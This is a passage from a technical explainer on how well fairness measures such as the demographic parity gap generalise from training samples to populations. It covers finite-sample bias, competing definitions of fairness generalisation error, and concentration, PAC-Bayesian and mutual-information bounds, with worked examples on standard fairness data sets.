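A larger sample reduces the bias slowly. With equal true rates of 30%, the expected plain gap falls from 0.073 with 50 people per group to 0.023 with 500 and 0.007 with 5,000. The bias depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 990 people in one group and 10 in the other, the expected plain gap is about 0.115, five times as large as with two groups of 500. Smoothing lowers it only to 0.108. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) reports the same upward bias in several measures that summarise differences across many groups.

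The bias comes from variation in predictions within a group. If a model rejects everyone, the gap is zero in every sample, so there is no bias.

Sampling noise inflates the measured risk more for criteria that divide people into smaller groups. For equalised odds, Laakom and colleagues compute a smoothed gap separately for people with positive and negative labels and add the two. Suppose 100 people split evenly into four cells of 25 by group and label, and the true acceptance rate is 30% in every cell. The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its expected risk in such a sample is about 0.19. Someone who compares this with the 0.070 for demographic parity might wrongly conclude that the model does worse on equalised odds.

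### Why accuracy has no such bias

A fixed model's error rate on new samples equals, on average, its error rate in the population, even when the samples are small, because the error rate is an average of per-person losses. Each person's loss is either 0 or 1 and doesn't depend on the other people in the sample.

The parity gap is not an average of this kind. One reason is that a person's weight depends on how many others in the sample belong to the same group. In a group of 10, one acceptance moves the smoothed mean by 1/12, and in a group of 990 by 1/992. Another reason is that the gap is an absolute value, so the same acceptance can raise or lower it. With 50 people per group, one more acceptance in the T = 0 group raises the gap by 1/52 if that group is ahead and lowers it by 1/52 if it is well behind. The loss assigned to that acceptance would therefore depend on the decisions about the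 other 99 people.

The fairness risk cannot be computed one person at a time and then averaged. A sample of one person leaves the other group empty, so the smoothed gap is that person's prediction divided by 3. Averaging over everyone gives a third of the overall mean prediction, which does not measure parity. Laakom and colleagues list this among the main difficulties in studying the generalisation error of fairness, because the sharpest existing tools for bounding the generalisation error of accuracy rely on splitting the risk into individual losses.

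### The generalisation error and its sign

Training produces a model from a random sample and may use random numbers of its own, so the resulting model is itself random. Laakom and colleagues write it as a capital W. Their Definition 1 is

fairness generalisation error = E[ F(W) − L(W, S) ],

where the average runs over training samples S and the models that training produces from them. Each model's fresh-sample risk is compared with its risk on the very sample that produced it. If one paired each model with an unrelated sample instead, the two terms would have the same average and the error would always be zero. A positive error means that models are, on average, more equal on their training data than on new samples of the same size, which is fairness overfitting.

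Definition 2 restates the same comparison as an experiment. 2n people are drawn and arranged in n pairs, and a fair coin toss decides which person in each pair goes into the training sample S. The other goes into a second sample, S̄. The model is trained on S, and its empirical fairness risk is computed on both samples. Since the people in S̄ were not used in training, the average of L(W, S̄) equals the average of F(W). Once the 2n people are fixed, only the n coin tosses determine who is in S, which makes it easier to estimate how much the model depends on its training data. Laakom and colleagues also use this design in their experiments.

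They define the error in this version as

E[ L(W, S) − L(W, S̄) ],

that is, training minus new data. This reverses the sign of Definition 1, so a model that overfits has a positive error under the first definition and a negative one under the second. The reversal looks like a slip, because the first figure in the paper shows test minus training. It doesn't affect the theorems, whose proofs for demographic parity start by taking the absolute value of the average difference. Anyone who computes the error from the printed formulas, however, should use the order in Definition 1 if a positive number is to mean overfitting.

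### From the generalisation error to the population gap

People who care about long-run rates want to know how much larger the population parity gap is than the gap in training. Definition 1 doesn't give that directly, but the two are linked by a simple identity, which follows from the definitions although Laakom and colleagues do not state it:

Δ(W) − L(W, S) = [ F(W) − L(W, S) ] − [ F(W) − Δ(W) ].

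Taking averages over training runs gives

population gap − training gap = fairness generalisation error − finite-sample bias.

Four cases show how the terms can differ. In each, the training sample has 50 people per group, new samples have the same group counts, and the training gap includes smoothing.

| Model | Training gap | Population gap | Fresh-sample risk | Generalisation error | Population gap − training gap |
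|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen without looking at the data, 30% accepted in both groups | 0.070 on average | 0 | 0.070 | 0 | −0.070 |
| Equal in training and in the population | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Equally unfair everywhere, 70% and 30% accepted | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Equal in training, 40% and 30% accepted in the population | 0 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.100 |

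In the first case, the model ignores the training data, so the average gap is the same on the training sample as on any new sample, and the generalisation error is exactly zero. A measure of overfitting should be zero here, because a model that ignored the data cannot have overfitted to it. Subtracting the training gap from the population gap gives −0.070 instead, which would wrongly suggest that the model is fairer on the population than on the training data.

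In the second case, the bank numbers its applications at random and considers only rules based on the last two digits. Each rule accepts 30 of the 100 possible endings, and because the digits are unrelated to group membership, it accepts 30% of each group in the population. There are so many of these rules that the bank can almost always find one that accepts exactly 15 of the 50 people in each group of its training sample. The training gap and the population gap are then both zero, but the generalisation error is 0.070.

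That model has overfitted in one sense. The bank picked it because its acceptance rates happened to be exactly equal in one sample, and they will seldom be exactly equal in another. An auditor who tests it on 100 new people should expect a gap of about 0.07. But its long-run acceptance rates are equal, and a different rule from the same family would do no better. The positive error arises because the rates were equal by chance in the training sample, and it does not indicate an increase in long-run inequality.

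The third model accepts 35 of 50 people in one group and 15 of 50 in the other, and does the same in the population. It has almost no generalisation error, though it is by far the most unequal of the four. The difference of 0.015 in the table's last column comes entirely from smoothing. Laakom and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low error can still have poor fairness in the population. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) also distinguishes between satisfying a fairness constraint and having that constraint generalise.

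In the last case, the model has a real gap of 0.10 that does not show up in training, which is what people usually worry about with fairness overfitting. The generalisation error is 0.110, not far from the 0.070 of the harmless second case. With samples this small, a positive error alone is weak evidence that a model treats the groups differently in the long run. With 5,000 people per group, the two errors would be about 0.100 and 0.007, which are easy to tell apart.

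The size of the test sample matters for the same reason. If a researcher trains the model in the second case on 100 people but tests it on 1,000, half from each group, the test gap will average about 0.023 instead of 0.070. With 10,000 test people, it will average about 0.007. The apparent generalisation error has then fallen by nine tenths, although the model and its training gap are unchanged. Definition 1 requires a new sample as large as the training sample. A researcher who uses a very large test set estimates the difference between the population gap and the training gap instead. Readers can compare published figures for "fairness generalisation" only if they know which of these the researchers measured.

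Because of the finite-sample bias, fresh-sample risk will also usually fall as the sample size grows, even if the models' population gaps stay the same. Part of any improvement with more data may therefore come from a smaller bias in the measurement.

The generalisation error still provides some information about long-run rates. Without smoothing, the finite-sample bias is never negative, so the average population gap is at most the average training gap plus the generalisation error. In the second case this limit is 0.07 too high. With smoothing, the population gap can exceed the limit, as in the third case, where the limit is 0.385 and the population gap is 0.400. For given group counts, the excess is at most 2/(n + 2), where n is the smaller group's count. This is 0.04 for a group of 50 and 0.17 for a group of 10.

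### Other ways to define the error

Bastian and colleagues compare the training sample with the population directly. They define a group's risk as the average loss among its members, and the true fairness risk as the absolute difference between the two groups' risks. To obtain demographic parity, they score every prediction against a positive label, whatever the person's true label. With a 0-or-1 loss, a group's risk is then the share of its members that the model refuses, and the gap in refusal rates equals the gap in acceptance rates. The empirical version uses each group's average loss in the sample without smoothing, so it is undefined when a group is empty.

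In this framework, the error is the absolute difference between the population gap and the training gap:

| Δ(W) − training gap |.

Bastian and colleagues use it to generalise a theorem that Oneto and colleagues published in 2020 for equal opportunity, a criterion that compares only people whose true label is positive. The theorem's guarantee holds for all but a small fraction of possible training samples, whereas Definition 1 concerns only the average over them. If the population gap exceeds the training gap by 0.10 in half of all training runs and falls short by 0.10 in the other half, the signed differences average zero, but the absolute difference is 0.10 in every run. A bank that trains its model only once therefore has good reason to prefer the absolute difference.

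The absolute difference treats a model that is fairer in the population than in training as just as wrong as one that is less fair by the same amount. It also mixes the effect of training with ordinary sampling error, which Definition 1 removes on average. As a result, it isn't zero even for a model chosen without looking at the data. In the first case in the table above, it averages 0.073 with plain means, entirely because of chance in the training sample.

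Zamani and colleagues use the same population gap but change the denominators in the sample. Let p0 and p1 be the true shares of the two groups in the population. Their empirical gap is

| (sum of predictions over people with T = 1) / (n p1) − (sum of predictions over people with T = 0) / (n p0) |.

The denominators are the expected numbers of people from each group rather than the numbers actually sampled. They cannot be zero as long as both groups exist, so the formula needs no smoothing. They also don't vary from sample to sample, so the difference inside the absolute value is an ordinary average of per-person terms. For a fixed model, the expected value of this difference is exactly the signed population gap, but taking the absolute value still creates an upward bias.

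This convenience means the number can misstate inequality in a particular sample. Suppose each group makes up half the population, but a sample of 100 people contains 60 from one and 40 from the other. If the model accepts 30% of each, the formula gives 18/50 − 12/50, a gap of 0.12, though the observed rates are identical. A model that accepts everybody would have an average gap of about 0.16 in random samples of 100 people, only because the group counts vary. Zamani and colleagues use the true shares deliberately, to isolate the effect of adapting the model to its data. They note that substituting the observed shares adds another source of error. A bank would also need the true shares among all its potential applicants, which it may not know.

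They then study the average absolute difference between this empirical gap and the population gap. If training always keeps the empirical gap below some tolerance, the average population gap is at most that tolerance plus the average absolute difference. But the tolerance must apply to the gap computed with the true shares, so a bank that has equalised its observed acceptance rates hasn't necessarily met it.

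The following table compares the three definitions. The last column is for a model that accepts 30% of each group and was chosen without looking at the data. The sample has 100 people, and the groups are equally large in the population. The group counts are fixed at 50 each in the second row and random in the third.

| Source | Gap in training | Compared with | Summary | Average value for the fixed model |
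|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laakom and colleagues | Smoothed group means | Average gap in new samples of the same size | Signed average over training runs | 0 |
| Bastian and colleagues | Plain group means | Population parity gap | Limit that holds for most training samples | 0.073 |
| Zamani and colleagues | Sums divided by expected group counts | Population parity gap | Average absolute difference | 0.087 |

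Definition 1 measures how much of the equality seen in training will disappear when someone repeats the measurement on new people. It is best suited to comparing training methods, because a method that does not exploit the sample scores zero. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular model's long-run gap is below 0.05 needs a statement about the population gap that holds with high probability, as in Bastian and colleagues' approach. The definition by Zamani and colleagues is mainly useful for theory, where it separates the influence of training from the randomness of the group counts.

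Someone who cares about actual outcomes, and therefore counts chance differences, needs the expected gap among the people the model will be used on. None of the three measures this directly, and the number of people the model is used on rarely equals the size of the training sample. A bank may train a model on 100 past applicants and then use it on 10,000 new ones. If the groups are equally large and the true acceptance rate is 30% in both, the fresh-sample risk at the training size is 0.070, but the expected gap among the 10,000 is only 0.007. Conversely, a small employer could use a model trained on thousands of people to choose among 20 candidates.

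## Theory: guarantees for a fixed classifier or a class of classifiers

A bank can calculate an upper limit on its model's parity gap in the population by adding a margin for chance to the gap it measures on a sample. The margin depends on how many people from each group are in the sample. It also grows with the number of models that training could have chosen, and is smallest for a model the bank fixed before seeing the data. The theorems all assume that people are sampled independently from the population to which the bank will apply the model, so they don't guarantee the limit if next year's applicants differ from last year's.

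### One classifier, fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. The probability that it strays by more than t is at most

2 exp(−2nt²).

A group's acceptance rate is an average of this kind. Allow each of the two groups a failure probability of δ/2, and solve for t. The margin for a group of n people is then √(ln(4/δ) / (2n)). The probability that at least one group exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of the two failure probabilities, which is δ. This step is called a union bound. If neither group exceeds its margin, the difference between the two rates is off by at most the two margins together. Hence, for all but a fraction δ of possible samples,

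|population gap − sample gap| ≤ √(ln(4/δ) / (2n0)) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2n1)).

At 95% confidence, with 1,000 people in each group, each margin is 0.047 and the total is 0.094. A bank that observes a gap of 0.02 can therefore rule out a population gap above 0.114. If the sample of 2,000 is instead split into groups of 1,900 and 100, the margins are 0.034 and 0.148 and the total is about 0.18. Doubling the larger group to 3,800 would reduce the total only to 0.17, whereas adding 100 people to the smaller group would reduce it to 0.14.

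These margins are cautious because adding the two errors allows for the unlikely case in which both groups are at their limits in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the rates gives margins of 0.061 for the balanced sample and 0.139 for the unbalanced one. The usual normal approximation, with 30% of each group accepted, gives 0.040 and 0.092. Theorists mostly add the errors anyway, because that argument extends easily to models chosen by training.

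### Choosing the classifier on the same data

The calculation fails if the bank used the same sample to choose the classifier. Suppose the bank has a million rules to choose from, each of which accepts 30% of one group and 40% of the other in the population. With 1,000 people per group, a sample gap below 0.006 would differ from the true gap by more than the margin of 0.094. The chance of this is about four in a million for any particular rule, so on average about four of the million rules will look almost perfectly equal in the sample. A training method that optimises for parity will pick one of them, and new applicants will then face a gap of 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule separately, but the bank has selected a rule for which the rare failure occurred.

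The simplest fix is to divide the failure probability among all K rules that training could have chosen. Each group's margin becomes √(ln(4K/δ) / (2n)), and the guarantee then covers every rule, including whichever one the bank picks. The margin grows slowly with K because it depends only on K's logarithm. With 1,000 people per group, the total margin rises from 0.094 for one rule to 0.15 for a thousand rules and 0.19 for a million.

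The margin can still be too large to be useful. The bank in the previous section that accepted 30 of the 100 possible endings of an application number had about 3 × 10²⁵ rules to choose from. With 50 people per group, the total margin is 1.59, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The margin is this large even though every one of those rules has a population gap of zero, because the calculation takes no account of the rules beyond how many there are.

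### Guarantees for a whole class

Many classes of models are infinite, so one cannot count their members. Theorists instead measure how flexible a class is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, comes from a thought experiment: give each of n people a random sign, +1 or −1, and look for the classifier in the class whose acceptances best match the signs. In symbols,

R(n) = E[ max over classifiers f of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ],

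where σᵢ is the random sign of person i, and one takes the least favourable set of n people. A class that can accept any set of people whatever can always accept exactly those with the commoner sign, so its complexity is at least one half. For simpler classes, it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A guarantee that holds for all members of a class at once is called uniform convergence.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, proved a guarantee of this kind for demographic parity. Their training method is a game in which one player proposes classifiers and the other sets penalties for violating parity. The result is a randomised classifier, a list of classifiers with a probability for each. They showed that with probability at least 1 − δ, every randomised classifier built from the class satisfies

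|sample acceptance rate − true acceptance rate| ≤ 2R(n) + 2/√n + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

in a group with n sampled members. Randomising costs nothing extra, because a mixture's acceptance rate is the weighted average of its members' rates, and its error therefore cannot exceed the largest error among them.

The last term is Hoeffding's margin again, and the first accounts for choosing the classifier from a class. The middle term arises because the formula covers many fairness criteria. It can be dropped for demographic parity, and *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (2022) gives a parallel proof without it. For a simple class with a complexity of 1/√n, the total margin without the middle term at 95% confidence is 0.22 for two groups of 1,000 and 0.43 for groups of 1,900 and 100. The parallel proof also covers more than two groups, by a union bound. Going from two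 groups to ten raises the last term by only 17% if group sizes stay the same, but dividing a fixed sample among ten groups also makes each group smaller, which has a much larger effect.

In their analysis of the complete training method, Agarwal and colleagues measured violations as the distance between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. With two groups, the parity gap is the sum of the two distances. If the method runs long enough and aims at exact parity, and the complexity of the class shrinks at the usual rate, each group's distance in the population is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of people from that group in the training data. Halving the bound for every group therefore takes about four times as many people from the smallest group.

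The theorem also covers accuracy, which is why training allows a parity gap in the sample as large as the sampling error. The best classifier with exact parity in the population will usually show a small gap in any sample, so a stricter rule could exclude it. The tolerance means that sampling error counts twice in the final limit, once for the tolerance itself and once for the difference between sample and population, but it allows the method's error rate to come close to that of the most accurate randomised classifier that satisfies parity in the population. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to handle more than two possible outcomes and gives generalisation bounds for that case.

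The proof by Agarwal and colleagues largely follows an earlier one for equalised odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). The earlier proof limits the error in four cells, one for each combination of group and label. For a single fixed classifier, the margin is 2√(ln(16/δ) / (nP)), where P is the population share of the rarest cell. If a sample is expected to contain about 100 people from that cell, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.48. The paper also gives a reason for tolerating small gaps. If one cell has two people and another has three, the acceptance rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only if the classifier accepts everybody in both cells or nobody in either.

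Woodworth and colleagues asked whether the dependence on the size of the class is real or only a weakness of the proofs. They constructed a class and a population for which a classifier trained under a fairness constraint is, at least half the time, unfair in the population by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Some dependence is therefore unavoidable for this way of training. With a million classifiers and 1,000 people expected in the rarest cell, however, the amount is only about 0.009, far below the margins in the upper bounds. Their remedy was to train on half the data and use the other half to adjust the decisions. The adjustment sets only four numbers, the probability of acceptance for each combination of group and original decision, and the final fairness guarantee no longer depends on the original class.

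### The PAC-Bayesian approach

A uniform guarantee has the same margin for every classifier in the class, regardless of how training found it. In PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"), the margin depends on the result of training. Before seeing the data, the bank chooses a probability distribution over the classifiers in a class, called the prior, π. After training, it has a second distribution, the posterior ρ, which puts more weight on classifiers that did well. Despite the names, the bank doesn't have to use Bayes' rule to get from the prior to the posterior.

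The bounds apply to the Gibbs classifier, which draws a new model from the posterior for each person and uses that model's decision. Their penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(ρ‖π) = the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over models h drawn from ρ.

It is zero if training left the prior unchanged and grows as the posterior concentrates on models that the prior gave little weight.

Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *PAC-Bayes and Fairness*, applied this approach to fairness for the first time. The general version by Bastian and colleagues gives, for demographic parity,

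population gap ≤ training gap + √((KL + ln(4√n0/δ)) / (2n0)) + √((KL + ln(4√n1/δ)) / (2n1)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once. Both gaps are those of the Gibbs classifier.

The proof has the same structure as the calculation for a fixed classifier. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two gaps is at most the sum of the errors in the two groups' rates. An older PAC-Bayesian theorem by McAllester bounds each error with failure probability δ/2, and a union bound combines the two bounds.

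The following figures are for a uniform prior over a million rules, 1,000 people per group and 95% confidence.

| Posterior | KL | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the prior | 0 | 0.125 |
| Equal weight on 1,000 rules | 6.9 | 0.172 |
| All weight on one rule | 13.8 | 0.208 |

The union bound over the same million rules gave 0.19. PAC-Bayes is therefore slightly worse here if the bank uses a single rule, and better if it spreads weight over many.

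A good prior reduces the penalty, but the bank may not use the training sample to pick one. Oneto and colleagues therefore define the prior in terms of the population. Each model's weight in the prior falls exponentially with a combination of its true error rate and its true unfairness. Although nobody can compute this prior, one can still bound the KL divergence, because the posterior uses the same formula with the sample values, which are close to the true ones. According to Bastian and colleagues, the method is hard to implement and can be numerically unstable.

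### A tighter bound

Bastian and colleagues replaced McAllester's theorem with a sharper one by Seeger and Maurer. It measures the distance between a group's observed rate q and its true rate p by

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and limits this quantity to (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n. The set of values of p that satisfy the limit is an interval around q, with a lower end L and an upper end U. If the first group's true rate lies between L0 and U0 and the second group's between L1 and U1, then the population gap is at most the larger of U0 − L1 and U1 − L0. Their Theorem 4.1 is this statement, with a failure probability of δ/4 for each of the four ends.

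By Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) is at least 2(q − p)², so the new interval lies inside McAllester's at any given confidence. It is only slightly narrower when acceptance rates are moderate but much narrower when they are close to 0 or 1, because such extreme rates vary little from sample to sample. The table compares the two limits at 95% confidence, with no KL penalty, when both groups have the same observed rate and 1,000 members.

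| Share of each group accepted | Limit with McAllester's theorem | Limit in Theorem 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| 30% | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 3% | 0.125 | 0.045 |

Bastian and colleagues describe their bound as tighter in general, but in the first row it is slightly looser because their proof divides δ into quarters, while the older proof needs only halves. Halves would also be enough for the new bound, since the theorem by Seeger and Maurer gives both ends of an interval at once. With that change, the new bound would never be looser than the older one.

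### From random to deterministic decisions

A guarantee for the Gibbs classifier may not hold for any of the models it draws from. In an extreme example from Bastian and colleagues, one model refuses everyone in group a and accepts everyone in group b, and another does the opposite, so each has a parity gap of 1. If the Gibbs classifier chooses between them with equal probability, each person has a 50% chance of acceptance and the gap is 0.

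One can defend the random classifier if parity concerns long-run rates and the bank draws a new model for each applicant. If the bank draws once and keeps the model, one group gets no loans. A weighted majority vote can have the same problem. Suppose the first model has a weight of 0.51 and the second 0.49. The Gibbs classifier then accepts 49% of group a and 51% of group b, a gap of 0.02. The majority vote always follows the first model, so its gap is 1.

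For error rates, a well-known inequality connects the two kinds of classifier: the majority vote's error rate is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. It doesn't help with parity, because a limit on a difference between two rates needs a lower limit on one rate as well as an upper limit on the other. Bastian and colleagues therefore used a decomposition that Leblanc and Germain, two members of the team, had published in 2025. For demographic parity, it works as follows within each group. Let r be the share of people whom the vote refuses and g the Gibbs classifier's refusal rate. Among people whom the vote refuses, the Gibbs classifier refuses with average probability u, and among those whom the vote accepts, with average probability v. Then g = ru + (1 − r)v, and so

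r = (g − v) / (u − v).

PAC-Bayes bounds g, and the voting weights bound u and v. In the simplest case, the weights add up to 1 and the Gibbs classifier picks one voter at random, with probability equal to its weight. Let s be the weight of the heavier set when the voters are divided into two sets whose total weights are as nearly equal as possible. Any winning majority has a weight of at least s and any losing minority has a weight of at most 1 − s, so u is at least s and v is at most 1 − s. Therefore r lies between (g − 1 + s)/s and g/s.

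With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, s is 0.7. If the Gibbs classifier refuses 40% of a group, the vote refuses between 14% and 57%, before allowing for sampling error. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the voters can split evenly, and the range is 0% to 80%. If one voter has all the weight, the vote refuses exactly 40%. The method therefore gives good guarantees when a few voters dominate and poor ones when many voters have similar weights.

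### Training on the bound itself

Since the PAC-Bayesian theorems hold for every posterior at once, a bank may choose the posterior that gives the best guarantee, using the same data, without invalidating it. Bastian and colleagues turned this into a training method. It minimises

(1 − λ) × (bound on the error rate) + λ × (bound on the parity gap),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on fairness. Freedom to choose the posterior doesn't extend to the prior. A bank that tried three priors and kept the best result would have to divide δ by three, which has the same effect as raising the KL penalty by 1.1.

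For the Gibbs classifier, ordinary gradient descent can minimise this objective. For the majority vote, Bastian and colleagues rule out direct minimisation because the limits on u and v depend on finding the most even split of the voters, which is a discrete problem. They instead start from the Gibbs solution and adjust the weights with three heuristics: setting the smallest weights to zero, shifting weight from small ones to large ones, and scaling all of them up. They repeat each step as long as it improves the guarantee.

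They tested the method on four public data sets. Adult, the census income data, has 48,842 people. COMPAS has 5,278 criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will not reoffend within two years. German Credit has 1,000 borrowers with good or bad credit. MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, has 15,839 people, and the model predicts who will have fewer than ten medical visits. The voters were decision stumps, which compare one feature with one threshold, and each feature had ten thresholds. They held out a random 20% of each data set for testing, tried seven values of λ and three families of distributions, and averaged over five random seeds. They reported the setting with the best bound on the parity gap.

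The two rows of stochastic values in their printed table of bounds are probably swapped. The table lists the smaller values under the older method of Oneto and colleagues, but the paper's discussion describes the new bound as tighter. Several of the smaller values also match almost exactly those for the majority vote, which rest on the new bound too. The following table therefore assigns the smaller values to the new bound.

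| Data and sensitive attribute | Majority vote: test error | Test gap | Bound on gap | Gibbs classifier: test error | Test gap | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 20.3% | 0.038 | 0.053 | 42.6% | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Adult, race | 20.3% | 0.015 | 0.041 | 20.3% | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| COMPAS, sex | 36.3% | 0.149 | 0.242 | 49.4% | 0.023 | 0.129 |
| COMPAS, race | 36.3% | 0.170 | 0.271 | 49.5% | 0.021 | 0.115 |
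| German Credit, sex | 29.4% | 0.029 | 0.099 | 29.4% | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| German Credit, age | 29.4% | 0.039 | 0.192 | 29.4% | 0.039 | 0.192 |
| MEPS, sex | 15.1% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 16.3% | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| MEPS, race | 15.1% | 0.063 | 0.389 | 45.3% | 0.012 | 0.079 |

Every average test gap is below the corresponding bound, as expected. On Adult, the bounds are also tight enough to be useful. A bank could promise a population gap of about 0.05 or less without holding out any data. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the test set alone would give about 0.08 for the majority vote on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute.

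The improvement over the older bound was greatest on German Credit, where the limit for sex fell from 0.278 to 0.099 with no change in the classifier's test results. This would be expected if the classifier accepted nearly everyone. Its error rate of 29.4% suggests that it did, because 70% of the borrowers have good credit, so accepting everyone gives an error rate of 30%. The test gaps for German Credit are also very imprecise. The younger group makes up 15% of the data, or about 30 people in a test set of 200, so changing the decision for one of them moves the gap by about 0.033.

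Some of the other low gaps come from classifiers that hardly predict anything. On COMPAS, 53% of defendants did not reoffend, so predicting that nobody will reoffend gives an error rate of 47%. The Gibbs classifiers do worse, at about 49%, which is close to tossing a coin. On Adult by sex, the Gibbs classifier's error rate is 42.6%, against 24% for a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. Much of this is because the classifiers were selected only for their parity guarantee, and tossing a coin satisfies parity perfectly. The population-based prior of Oneto and colleagues produced classifiers even closer to random. On Adult by sex, it gave an error rate of 49.6%, a test gap of 0.0001 and the lowest bound of any method, 0.035. Nearly all of that 0.035 is allowance for sampling error. For the equally random classifier on German Credit by age, where the groups are much smaller, the bound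 was 0.266.

The majority votes predict better, but they also have much larger gaps on COMPAS, and their guarantees are almost useless on MEPS. For MEPS by sex, the test gap is 0.045 and the bound is 0.398, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across the five runs. Bastian and colleagues suspect that the rules of thumb for adjusting the weights work less well on MEPS, which has 41 features while the other data sets have ten or fewer. More features mean more stumps, and the limits on u and v are weak when many stumps have similar weights. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 3,168 people in the test set, would have given a limit of about 0.12 for this classifier.

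## Theory: bounds from how much the model depends on its training data

A model can overfit its training sample only to the extent that it depends on that sample. Laakom and colleagues used this to bound the fairness generalisation error in terms of how much the model reveals about its training data and how many people each group contributes to that data. Their proof has a gap, which can be closed when the group counts are fixed in advance. Two of their bounds for large models are false as stated.

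### Mutual information between model and sample

The PAC-Bayesian bounds in the previous section used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far training moves a bank from its prior. The mutual information between the model and its training sample is the average of that divergence over possible samples, when the prior is the average result of training. It is zero if the model is independent of the sample, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If training always produces one of K models, the mutual information is at most ln K nats, or about 0.69 nats for two models.

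Suppose the bank has 500 applicants from each group and two unrelated rules that each accept 30% of both groups in the population. In new samples of this size, each rule has an average gap of 0.023. The bank computes both gaps on its training sample and keeps the rule with the smaller one. The chosen rule's training gap averages about 0.013, so the generalisation error is about 0.01. With a thousand such rules, the bank could find one with a training gap near zero, but its choice would then contain up to 6.9 nats of information about the sample.

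### The derivation of Theorem 1

Start with how far one person can move the empirical fairness risk. With groups of 900 and 100, a changed prediction for someone in the small group moves the smoothed gap by at most 1/102, and in the large group by at most 1/902. If someone from the other group takes that person's place, both group means change. Lemma 3 of Laakom and colleagues covers every case with the sum

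β = 1/(n0 + 2) + 1/(n1 + 2).

This is 0.011 for groups of 900 and 100, and 0.004 for two groups of 500.

Lemma 2 converts this into a limit on the variance of the risk for a fixed model w. It uses the Efron–Stein inequality, by which the variance of a function of n independent people is at most a sum of n terms, one per person. Each term is the average squared error of a guess at the function's value that ignores that person. A good guess is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the risk could take as the person varies. The risk is never more than β/2 from the midpoint, so each term is at most the average of β²/4, and

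variance of L(w, S) ≤ (n/4) E[β²].

The average over β is necessary because the group counts vary from sample to sample.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then brings in the information. It compares two ways of pairing models with samples. In one, each model goes with the sample that produced it. In the other, each model goes with an unrelated sample. For any function h of a model and a sample, and any number λ,

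I ≥ λ × (average of h over trained pairs) − ln(average of exp(λh) over unrelated pairs),

where I is the mutual information. If h is almost always close to zero for unrelated pairs, it can have a large average over trained pairs only if the model reveals a lot about its sample.

Let h be the model's fresh-sample fairness risk minus its risk on the sample. Over unrelated pairs h averages zero, and over trained pairs it averages the generalisation error, G. Suppose that, for some number v, the average of exp(λh) over unrelated pairs is at most exp(λ²v/2). Then

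I ≥ λG − λ²v/2

for every λ. The right-hand side is largest at λ = G/v, where it equals G²/(2v), so G is at most √(2vI). If v is the limit on the variance, the result is Theorem 1 for the full sample:

G ≤ √( (n/2) × E[β²] × I ).

With one nat of information, the limit is 0.089 for fixed groups of 500 and 500, and 0.244 for fixed groups of 900 and 100. For a given sample size, β is smallest when the groups are equal. Laakom and colleagues present this link to group imbalance as new. The guarantee by Agarwal and colleagues in the previous section already weakened when a group was small, although it did not measure how much a particular training method depends on its data.

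The information term covers only features and sensitive attributes, not labels, because the parity gap depends only on predictions and attributes. Storing the outcomes of past loans would therefore not increase the bound if it revealed nothing about the borrowers' features or groups. In practice, labels are related to features, so a model that memorises labels usually reveals something about the features too.

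Unlike the bound for demographic parity, the bound for equalised odds includes the labels in its information term, and it replaces β with the size of the smallest of the four cells formed by group and label. With 1,000 people split equally among the four cells and one nat of information, the bound is 0.177, twice the figure for demographic parity. If two cells have 50 people each and the other two have 450 each, the bound rises to 0.86.

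### The step from variance to exponential moments

The derivation needs a limit on the average of exp(λh), called an exponential moment. Laakom and colleagues obtain it by combining the variance bound with Hoeffding's lemma. But Hoeffding's lemma is about ranges. If a variable averages zero and always lies in an interval of length r, then

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²r²/8).

Such a variable has a variance of at most r²/4, so under the lemma we can set v to r²/4, but not to the variance itself, which can be far smaller when large values are rare.

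Take a variable that is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and subtract its mean. The variance is 0.0099. At λ = 5 the exponential moment is

exp(−0.05) × (0.99 + 0.01 × exp(5)) ≈ 2.35,

whereas the variance in place of r²/4 would allow only exp(25 × 0.0099/2) ≈ 1.13. The rare value of 1 contributes little to the variance but a great deal to the exponential moment.

This matters because training can select models for which the training sample is a rare one. Suppose a bank has a vast number of rules, each with an independent 1% chance of passing some test on the training data, and it always picks one that passes. The chosen rule carries ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of information about the data. Choosing this way raises the average of the yes/no variable for passing the test from 0.01 to 1, an increase of 0.99. The formula √(2vI), with v set to that variable's original variance, would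 allow an increase of only 0.30.

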